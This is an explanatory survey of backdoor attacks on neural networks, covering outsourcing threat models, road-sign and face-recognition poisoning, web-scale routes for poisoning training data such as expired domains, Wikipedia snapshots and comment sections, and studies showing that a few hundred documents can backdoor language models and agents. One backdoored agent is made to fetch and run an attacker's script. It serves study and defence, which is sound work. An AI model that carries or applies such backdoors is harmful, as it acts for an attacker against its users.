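# Data outsourcing and model outsourcing as threat models for backdoor attacks

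## Backdoors and the two ways of outsourcing

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or property that an attacker chose in advance. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might work properly for years and still admit anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses. Most backdoor research dates from 2017 or later, and much of it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

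To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to influence the model before the victim uses it. One way is to supply the training data or the model itself. In data outsourcing, the victim trains the model but gets some or all of the training data, or its labels, from others. In model outsourcing, the victim hires someone to train the model or downloads one that already exists. Each of these is a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can alter and wants. Which one applies largely determines how much the attacker can do and how much the victim can inspect.

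### What a test on held-out data measures

The classifiers here are neural networks. A neural network takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. It computes the scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds some constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. A person chooses the architecture, which is the number of layers, their sizes and the non-linear function they use. Training then determines the weights, of which there may be millions.

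Training requires a set of pictures x₁ … x_S with known labels z₁ … z_S. A loss function L measures how far the network's output for a picture lies from that picture's label. The training program then looks for the weights Θ that make the sum of the losses as small as possible:

Θ* = argmin over Θ of Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here F_Θ is the network with weights Θ. No practical method solves this exactly, so the program adjusts the weights in small steps over many passes through the data, which takes a lot of computing time for a large network. The formula has no term for whether a label is true. Suppose some of the pictures show stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit". Training will favour weights that reproduce that label because they give a lower loss.

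Developers test a trained network on labelled pictures kept out of training, called held-out data, and the share it classifies correctly is its accuracy. For a model with a backdoor, researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class from the attack success rate, since classifying a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign is not evidence that the backdoor works. An attacker wants a clean accuracy about equal to that of an honestly trained model and an attack success rate near 100%.

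A test on held-out data measures only clean accuracy. The victim's test pictures are ordinary and carry no triggers, so they can't be used to measure the attack success rate. Collecting more of them would only make the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. To measure the attack success rate, the victim would have to test with the trigger, which can be almost anything. In their experiments with handwritten digits, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, after checking that this corner was always dark in the unaltered pictures. No test image could therefore set off the backdoor by accident. On clean digits, the error rate of their backdoored networks was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network.

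### The stop-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues then turned to road-sign detection, where more is at stake. They used Faster R-CNN, a standard network that first picks out the regions of a photograph likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. They trained a clean baseline on 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. For the attack, they pasted a picture of a sticker, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign images, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training set. They did this with three different stickers, training a separate backdoored network for each.

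The attack leaves the network's architecture unchanged. Adding a second network to detect the sticker and override the first network's output would have been easier, but under the threat model the customer specifies the architecture and would notice an extra part. The sticker detector therefore had to fit into the weights of the network the customer ordered.

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits |
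| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoored networks' average accuracy stays close to the baseline's 90.0%, and the network with the flower trigger slightly exceeds it. But the network with the bomb trigger classifies only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly, 12 points below the baseline. A victim who compared the two class by class would have had reason to be suspicious. However, victims who outsource training usually don't have an honestly trained network to compare with. They have a minimum accuracy they will accept, and all three networks would probably have met it.

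Stickers also confuse classifiers without a backdoor. A second version of the attack, in which the yellow square made the network give a randomly chosen wrong answer, helps show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor. Adding the square to the signs reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% for a network without the backdoor and from 86.4% to 1.3% for the backdoored one. The trigger also worked on a physical sign. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

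The backdoor did leave traces inside the network, though measuring accuracy does not reveal them. In one of the later layers, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor through the training data but assumed an attacker who runs the training, which has since caused some confusion. In the digit experiments, they sometimes had to change the step size and other settings before training would converge. They counted this as within the attacker's powers, though someone who had only sold the images could not have done it.

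### One firm, two suppliers

Take a firm that makes cameras for cars and needs a traffic-sign classifier. It can be short of either of two things.

If the firm has engineers and computers but no pictures, it will look for data elsewhere. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, describe this as data outsourcing, in which the firm pays a third party to collect the data (for example, through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk), relies on volunteers, or gathers pictures from public websites. Suppose one of these sources includes stop signs with stickers and the wrong label. The firm's model will then have a backdoor, even though the firm trained its own architecture properly with its own code. The attacker need not deal with the firm directly. Guo and colleagues mention that an attacker could put poisoned pictures on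 the internet as bait and wait for someone to collect them.

If the firm has pictures but lacks the computers or expertise to train a network, it may hire a trainer. In Gu and colleagues' formalisation, the firm sends the trainer a description of the architecture, and the trainer sends back weights Θ′. The firm tests the network on held-out pictures that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the weights only if accuracy reaches some threshold a*. The threshold might come from the firm's knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or the contract. As long as the network meets the threshold, the trainer can do as it likes, including adding pictures and labels, changing the training settings, or writing some of the weights by hand. It can also add terms to the loss function that reward the backdoor directly, which is a large part of why a model supplier has more control than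 a data supplier.

The firm can instead download an already trained network from a model hub, a public platform where anyone can upload and download trained models. It either uses the network as it stands or fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data. The firm specifies nothing in this case, because the uploader has already picked the architecture, the data and often the validation set that comes with the model. But the uploader knows less about the firm than a hired trainer would. It may not know who will download the model, and it usually can't tell what classes the firm will want after fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues showed with Swedish road signs that a backdoor can partly survive such retraining.

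*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines the same two threat models and states more explicitly what the victim ends up with. The table combines these definitions with those of Ma and colleagues. The limits on the model supplier come mostly from the setting of Gu and colleagues.

| | Data outsourcing | Model outsourcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker knows | The data it supplies; according to Ma and colleagues, nothing about the architecture | All of the training data, and the architecture |
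| What it can change | A small part of the training data, preferably a few percent, often including the labels | Any amount of the training data, all labels, and the training process, including the loss function |
| What it cannot change | The architecture, the training process, and data from other sources | The architecture, if the victim specified it; the victim's own test data; whatever the victim does to the model after delivery |
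| What the victim holds afterwards | The full training data with the poisoned samples in it, and the model that it trained; perhaps no data that it knows to be clean | The trained model and a small amount of clean data of its own, but not the data that the attacker tampered with |

The last row is easy to misread in the case of hired training. The firm may well own the original pictures, because it sent them to the trainer, but it never sees the altered set the trainer used. Searching the originals for stickers would find none.

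Researchers draw the boundary between the two kinds of outsourcing differently. Ma and colleagues use "model outsourcing" only for hired training, while Qiu and colleagues also include a victim who takes a ready-made model from a platform such as Hugging Face, although the two papers appeared in the same year and share an author. *SGBA* (2021), which presents an attack designed to evade model inspection, also groups hired training with downloaded models, assuming in both cases that the attacker controls the whole training workflow and the user cannot interfere with it. Guo and colleagues don't call the two threat models outsourcing and instead use the terms "full control" and "partial control".

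The broad sense of model outsourcing, which covers both hiring a trainer and downloading a model, seems better. In both cases someone outside the firm produced the weights, and the firm has no reliable record of the training data. The two cases do differ in how well the attacker knows the firm and in who chose the architecture.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a data supplier knows. Ma and colleagues assume it doesn't know the architecture, while Guo and colleagues allow that it may have found out the architecture, the loss function and the training settings, though it can't change them. An attack that works without knowing the architecture is more worrying, since any contributor to a public dataset could try it.

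The oddest case is *BadNets*, which Ma and colleagues cite as an example of model outsourcing and Qiu and colleagues cite as an example of data outsourcing. Both have a point, because Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious trainer but used a method that a malicious data supplier could mostly carry out. When reading any paper in this field, it is safest to ask who runs the training program and to consider separately how the backdoor is planted.

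### The pair among other routes of attack

A supplier of data or models is not the only party who can plant a backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, distinguish six attack surfaces, according to the stage of a model's life at which the attacker gets in:

- Data collection, which is data outsourcing under another name.
- Outsourcing, in the narrow sense of hired training: the user defines the architecture, provides the data and leaves the training to a service.
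- Pretrained models, which the user downloads and builds on. This includes the case where an attacker takes a popular clean model, retrains it with a backdoor and redistributes it.
- Code poisoning, where the attacker tampers with a software library for machine learning, for instance with the code that computes the loss. The attacker never sees the victims' data or models, and may reach a great many of them.
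- Collaborative learning, where many participants train one model jointly without showing each other their data. Google has trained word prediction on users' phones in this way. A few malicious participants can be enough to plant a backdoor in the joint model.
- Post-deployment attacks, which alter the weights of a model that is already running, for example by flipping individual bits in the memory of a server that attacker and victim share.

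Model outsourcing in the broad sense thus covers two of the six surfaces. Gao and colleagues rate the attack success rate as "very high" for hired training and "medium" for pretrained models and collected data. These are summary judgements on the literature up to 2020, and nobody measured the rates under equal conditions, but the reasoning is plausible. A hired trainer and someone who uploads a pretrained model both control the data, the model and the training process, but the uploader usually needs some knowledge of the victim's later task for the backdoor to work well in it. Gao and colleagues add that the customer of a hired trainer is least able to defend itself, because the lack of skill or computing power that led it to hire someone also stops it from checking the work.

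*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists six attacker capabilities for attacks on classifiers and other predictive models. Training data control lets the attacker insert or modify some of the training samples. Model control lets it alter the weights. Source code control covers the training algorithm and the libraries it relies on. Testing data control lets the attacker alter the inputs that the finished model receives, and query access lets it send the model inputs and read the outputs. The sixth, label limit, is actually a restriction, under which the attacker can supply samples but can't control their labels.

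Under this scheme, a data supplier has training data control, and the label limit applies if someone else does the labelling. A model supplier has model control, and if it ran the training, it also had control of the training data and source code. In that case, it has two capabilities that a data supplier lacks, over the model and the source code. NIST notes that source code control is particularly relevant to backdoors when the victim outsources training to a more powerful entity.

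Discussions of suppliers tend to overlook that a backdoor does nothing until somebody presents the trigger. NIST's taxonomy therefore describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. In the camera firm's case, somebody has to put stickers on stop signs after the backdoor is planted. An attacker who can influence training but cannot reach the deployed model's inputs gains little from a trigger of this sort.

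### How common each situation is

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Of these, 48.1% said they take models from third parties and fine-tune them, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. Model outsourcing by download was thus common practice by 2023.

Grosse and colleagues recruited a non-random sample between April and July 2023 through Twitter, LinkedIn, personal contacts and Slack groups for people who work on machine learning, including one devoted to its security. They did not pay participants, and about a quarter of the participants answered only part of the questionnaire. Three quarters of the participants' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. The distributions of age, education and gender were similar to those in earlier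 studies, which is somewhat reassuring, but people who volunteer for a long questionnaire about AI projects may still differ from those who don't. An error of ten percentage points either way would not change the conclusion that fine-tuning other people's models is common.

The evidence on data outsourcing is more mixed. Only 6.6% of participants said that outsiders had access to their training data, and 71.6% said that outsiders had none. But data can be poisoned before a company obtains it. While 30.3% of participants said they used no data from public sources, 18% said either that more than half of their data came from such sources or that they did not know how much did. We can't tell from these figures how many companies buy pictures or labels from a contractor, as the camera firm does. They do suggest that researchers have often overestimated how much training data an attacker can alter.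 Of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, the range that participants reported least often. The other 12 assumed less than 10%, which fits more of the real cases.

Newer figures measure something slightly different. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* reports that 63% of respondents' organisations, and 72% of those in the technology industry, use an open source AI model. In *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, nearly half of respondents use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and almost all of these respondents also use closed models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites data from the software company Vercel, whose gateway routes customers' requests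 to various AI models. In June 2026 roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, and such models handled 29% of the text volume, up from 11% in April.

None of these three figures measures fine-tuning, and a company that reaches an open-weight model through a gateway never handles the weights. Many of the models also probably come from well-known laboratories rather than unknown uploaders. The numbers support the claim that reliance on other people's weights is widespread and probably growing, but they don't show how much of it is reckless. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) provides a more direct sign of carelessness. It studied downloadable models with known security problems and found over 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 code repositories, despite public warnings, as well as 419 fine-tuned derivatives.

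It is harder to establish how common outsourced training is. In 2017 Gu and colleagues took the popularity of cloud computing as evidence for it, and cited the price of a large Amazon machine, which rose to 144 dollars an hour two days before a major conference deadline. That price shows demand for computers, but someone who rents a machine and runs their own training program on it has handed over much less than someone who sends a description of a network and waits for the weights. In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) say that outsourced training is rare in practice, though they give no figure either.

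### Would a trainer risk its reputation?

Dawson and colleagues' second objection to the malicious trainer is that the companies that do offer training as a service depend on their reputation. Planting a backdoor in a customer's model would damage that reputation irreparably, so a sensible company would not do it. Dawson and colleagues also think it unreasonable to assume that outsiders can get into the training process without permission, and say that any real case of it would be "a catastrophic failure of operational security". They prefer data outsourcing, a threat model in which many people contribute to a shared dataset and a few of them are malicious.

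This argument is fairly convincing for the deliberate policy of a large, identifiable company, but it has gaps. Reputation deters only if somebody finds the backdoor and can say who put it there, and the ordinary acceptance test will not find it. Some defences make discovery even less likely. Ma and colleagues point out that methods which scrub every model as a precaution, without first checking for a backdoor, cannot deter attackers, because the victim never learns whether there was anything to remove.

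The objection also treats the company as a single actor. An employee who holds a grudge or has taken a bribe can alter a training run while risking mostly the employer's reputation. An intruder who breaks into the company's systems has no reputation there to lose. Such a break-in is a catastrophic security failure, but these do happen to companies, and a threat model should cover them.

The reputation objection has hardly any force for downloaded models. An uploader on a public hub can be anonymous, can abandon an account after use, and can start from somebody else's popular model, as Gao and colleagues describe, so that the copy benefits from a reputation the attacker didn't earn. A trustworthy original author doesn't help either if an attacker can swap the file on its way to the user. Gu and colleagues found such an opening in 2017 when they looked at how people obtained models from one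 popular repository. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tune third-party models, so downloading, the form of model outsourcing that the reputation argument fails to cover, is also the one with good evidence of wide use.

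## How a data supplier plants a backdoor

Suppose the camera firm buys 50,000 photographs of road signs from a contractor, and one of the contractor's employees mixes in a few dozen photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker on them and labels these photographs "speed limit". The firm then trains its classifier as usual.

The firm's own training program plants the backdoor, because the sum of losses that it minimises now has two parts:

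Σ L(F_Θ(x), z) over the clean pictures + Σ L(F_Θ(T(x)), t) over the poisoned pictures

Here T(x) is a picture x with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. The first part is small only if the network labels plain stop signs "stop", and the second only if it labels stop signs with a sticker "speed limit". The two groups differ only in the sticker, so weights that keep both parts small must make the network's output depend on it. A large network could instead memorise the poisoned pictures one by one, but because they all share the same conspicuous sticker, it usually learns to detect the sticker more easily. The clean pictures help the attacker by teaching the network to label ordinary stop signs correctly.

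As a data supplier, the employee controls only part of the data and has no control over the architecture or the training. The employee can't even choose the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The employee can test the attack on another network, but can't run the real training several times and deliver the best result. The firm can also inspect the poisoned examples at any time.

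### Altering pictures, labels or both

The employee's method is dirty-label poisoning, in which the label does not match the picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker needs few such pictures, even without knowing the network or the rest of the training data. They added about 50 poisoned pictures to a face-recognition set of about 600,000, and the trained network then identified more than 90% of triggered inputs as the person the attacker had chosen. Five poisoned pictures were enough for a backdoor that responded only to variations of one particular picture. The trigger could also be a physical object, such as a certain pair of reading glasses.

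Fifty pictures in 600,000 is less than 0.01%, so this attack doesn't depend on the unrealistically large shares of poisoned training data that, as Grosse and colleagues found, most backdoor papers assume.

Dirty-label poisoning carries a risk of discovery for the attacker. A faint trigger may escape notice, but anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see that the label is wrong. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, argue that human inspectors will reject such pictures and that the supplier's reputation will suffer. That is true if the inspectors see the pictures, but someone who checks a random 1% of Chen and colleagues' training set has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the 50 poisoned ones, and may well take it for an honest mistake.

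In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. In the firm's case, the employee would add a faint pattern to pictures of speed-limit signs, and would later show the classifier a stop sign with the same pattern. This is harder to make work than poisoning with wrong labels, because the network can already recognise a speed-limit sign by its genuine features, and relying on the pattern lowers the loss only a little further.

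Older clean-label attacks got around this by altering each poisoned picture in a way computed to confuse the victim's network. As Wang and colleagues point out, the attacker then had to know the network, sometimes including its weights, which a data supplier normally doesn't. Their own method relies on training programs shrinking large photographs before use. They construct a picture that shows one person at full size and another person, wearing the trigger, once the program has shrunk it. The attacker needs to know only the size to which the victim will shrink it, and one such picture can cover up to five common sizes. Six pictures were enough in their face-recognition experiment. However, the label matches only the full-size picture, so an inspector who looked at the shrunken version would see the wrong face.

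*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires no knowledge of the network. It chooses the pattern δ that maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, with a limit on how much δ may change any one pixel. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how the values of different pixels vary together. The quantity is large when δ changes an image in a way that natural images seldom vary. Neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar brightness, so under a simple model of that smoothness the best pattern makes every pixel differ from its neighbours, like a checkerboard.

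On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, adding the checkerboard to 20 pictures gave an attack success rate of 95.72%, with no pixel changed by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. On IN-100, which has about 130,000 pictures, it took 520 pictures and a stronger pattern to reach just over 83%. Those 520 pictures are only 0.4% of the whole set, but with 100 classes of similar size, they are about 40% of the target class. A clean-label attacker must therefore supply a large part of one class. Because the pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, it is probably more useful to someone who can send the model digital files than to someone who puts a sticker on a street sign.

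In label-only poisoning, the attacker can change the labels but not the pictures. A labelling service is in this position when a firm sends it the firm's own photographs. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes how such a service can use a feature that some of the pictures already have. If it labels every picture taken on a cloudy day "speed limit", the network may learn to associate clouds with that label.

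The experiments used a less obvious feature than clouds: a high weighted sum of the pixel values in a small square in the bottom right corner. The attacker gives the target label to the 5% of pictures with the highest sums. After training on CIFAR-10 with these labels, a common type of image network assigned the target class to 89.9% of test pictures that happened to have the feature. For other pictures, the attacker changed the corner slightly to raise the sum, and the network assigned the target class 48.2% of the time. Chance would give about 10%. When the attacker falsified 2% of the labels instead of 5%, most of the altered pictures were not assigned the target class.

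Because the labeller could not alter the pictures, it had to falsify 2,500 labels, and its backdoor was still less reliable than the one Yang and colleagues planted by altering 20 pictures in the same dataset. The trigger also occurs naturally in about one picture in twenty, so the backdoor often fires by accident, which should reduce clean accuracy by up to four percentage points. A held-out test might reveal that loss. But if the firm sends its test pictures to the same labeller, the labeller can falsify those labels too.

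### When the supplier is anyone with a website

In the attacks described so far, the victim chose its data supplier, but developers of large language models mostly don't. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, the corpus. Much of the corpus is copied from the public web, so anyone who publishes there can become a data supplier without the developer hearing of them. The text itself supplies the right answer, so there are no separate labels, and a poisoned document is one in which the attacker's chosen text follows the trigger.

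For years, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could get material into such a corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identified two ways to do it.

An attacker can exploit image datasets that are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files. The maintainers of LAION-400M publish about 400 million web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can serve new pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 dollars a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The buyer could change the pictures but not the captions, whereas a labeller can change only the labels.

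To find out whether this was enough, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of the dataset, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a picture chosen in advance. In a second test, it made a content filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Each attack targets one chosen picture and uses no trigger, so neither is a backdoor in the strict sense, but they show that an attacker can influence a model by controlling pictures without controlling their captions.

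The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site. Wikipedia took these twice a month, copying the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied and edit it just before. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer soon removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the documents in the English Wikipedia could be poisoned this way, although they made no edits themselves and acknowledged that account bans and limits on editing speed would lower the figure. Most of the other language editions they examined were more vulnerable.

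They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found only a domain speculator serving advertisements. After they informed the maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a user check whether a file has changed. The hashes stop the attack but also reject pictures that somebody has innocently resized. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes in 2023.

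### A constant number of documents

Earlier work had expressed the amount of web text an attacker needs as a share of the corpus, typically 0.1%. That was reassuring for developers of large models. A model with 13 billion weights needs about 260 billion tokens of training text by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, so an attacker would need about 260 million tokens of poison.

In October 2025, a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic undermined this reasoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on the amount of text the rule prescribes for its size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's text. Each poisoned document began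 with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

A successful backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for improbable, random-looking text, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, no model acquired a reliable backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's corpus. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus, a share more than 20 times as large, but the outcome was similar.

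The experiment varied model size and corpus size together, so it can't by itself show that either one is irrelevant. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would compensate for the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the text isolate the effect of corpus size by keeping model size fixed, and in those too the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. A plausible reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so training on more clean text does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

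In a second set of experiments, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The researchers continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights on data in which between 0.1% and 5% of the examples were poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when the researchers put many in the same training step. They think success may depend on the number of separate steps that move the weights towards the backdoor, but they did not test this further. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

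The result has fairly serious limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach a model, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code or getting past safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The study also did not put its pretrained models through the later training that turns them into products. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the corpus rather than producing enough of them, since someone with one guaranteed page could always make it longer.

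A constant number of poisoned examples may also matter to developers who buy small, specialised datasets. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, often written by contractors, so a malicious contractor is a data supplier. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Complying with harmful requests is a harmful behaviour, so this result already closes part of the gap that Anthropic mentions for fine-tuning.

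*SilentCall* (2026) repeated the comparison for agents, which are language models that act by calling other programs. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered inputs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even with the smallest clean set, where 750 would be 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and above. This supports the idea that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data, but the number here is several times higher than 250. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the evidence that it doesn't matter is much weaker than in the pretraining study.

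### What the share still determines

Clean data did have one effect in *SilentCall*: it kept the backdoor conditional. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger, so a tester could catch it without knowing the trigger. An attacker with a small dataset therefore has a narrow range to work within, because they need enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor but no more than there are clean ones. In a corpus of billions of documents, the upper limit hardly matters.

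The share also affects how much the poison harms ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with a share ε of corrupted text, and matching models without any. They then compared the two on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

The exponent a was not a whole number, and the fitted curve shifted with the model's size and the length of training. The non-integer exponent is surprising because a fully trained clean model sits at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. If a little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, the loss should rise in proportion to ε², and a should be 2. Halder and colleagues prove that this is the generic result whenever the training objective depends smoothly on ε around such a minimum, so something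 in real training must break that assumption.

Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They work this out in a simplified regression model, where the chance of a value above u falls as u⁻ᑫ, so a smaller q means heavier tails. The method limits the influence of extreme values. A loose limit preserves more genuine signal but lets the poison have more effect, and the best compromise depends on ε. If the number of quantities to estimate grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If examples first become plentiful relative to those quantities, it is 2 − 2/q. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so halving the share of poison reduces the damage by about a third in the first case and about 60% in the second.

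These results are compatible with a constant count of poisoned documents, because Halder and colleagues measured performance on clean text and planted no backdoors. A model could learn a backdoor from 250 documents while its perplexity on clean text barely changes. Together, the two findings suggest that developers will find attacks harder to detect as the corpus grows, because a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it and does less of the damage that might reveal the attack. This inference is tentative because the power law comes from poison shares much larger than 0.00016%.

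### From a web comment to the training corpus

An attacker with 250 documents still has to get them past the developer. Wikipedia, the route in Carlini and colleagues' second attack, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach those pages through their comment sections, and estimated what would survive at each stage:

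- They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- On copies of such pages they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of these.
- They then applied the filters used for Dolma 3. General rules on length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Together that makes about 5.5%.

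Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.13%, so if an attacker tries pages at random, about 13 in 10,000 will end up in the corpus with the comment intact. Graf and colleagues conclude that 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible for automated commenting software. Because most of those pages have no comments, the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments at the rates Graf and colleagues estimate.

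That figure is probably too low. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, and a page that displays comments may still block automated ones. The threshold of 250 comes from the 2025 study, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, many of them gibberish, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged under 40 words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each inside a longer page, can plant a backdoor. Some developers also now use a model to rewrite web text before training, which in Graf and colleagues' tests removed the signal of gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of false claims in natural language.

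Researchers pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text containing between 0.001% and 0.1% poison. The poisoned text consistently favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. Because this attack has no trigger, it produces a bias, not a backdoor. With 0.1% poison, the models preferred the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did.

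Graf and colleagues controlled the share of poisoned data rather than the count, but their figures allow a rough check on the constant-count result. The model with 65 million weights was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, a share of 0.01%, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The model with 709 million weights was trained on about 284,000, a share of 0.001%, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. Similar counts had similar effects even though the shares differed by a factor of ten. This is only one comparison, across models of different sizes, but it is consistent with the 2025 study.

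### From the corpus to a finished agent

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then train it further to give preferred answers or complete tasks. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor from pretraining can survive this training and still produce an action. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. Using only clean data, they then trained each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer's terminal. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time.

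One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which may occur in a user's own request. The agent got 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the attack counted as successful if at least one attempt contained the command. After all the clean training, the attack succeeded against the 4-billion-weight agent on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The rates per attempt were 50.9% and 1.8%. The 32-attempt measure is fair for an agent that meets the same trigger many times, but it overstates the danger of the rare string in any one conversation.

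The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while others stated the connection in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. With the file path as trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with prose and 3.2% with imitated conversations. Prose is also harder for a filter to detect. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command.

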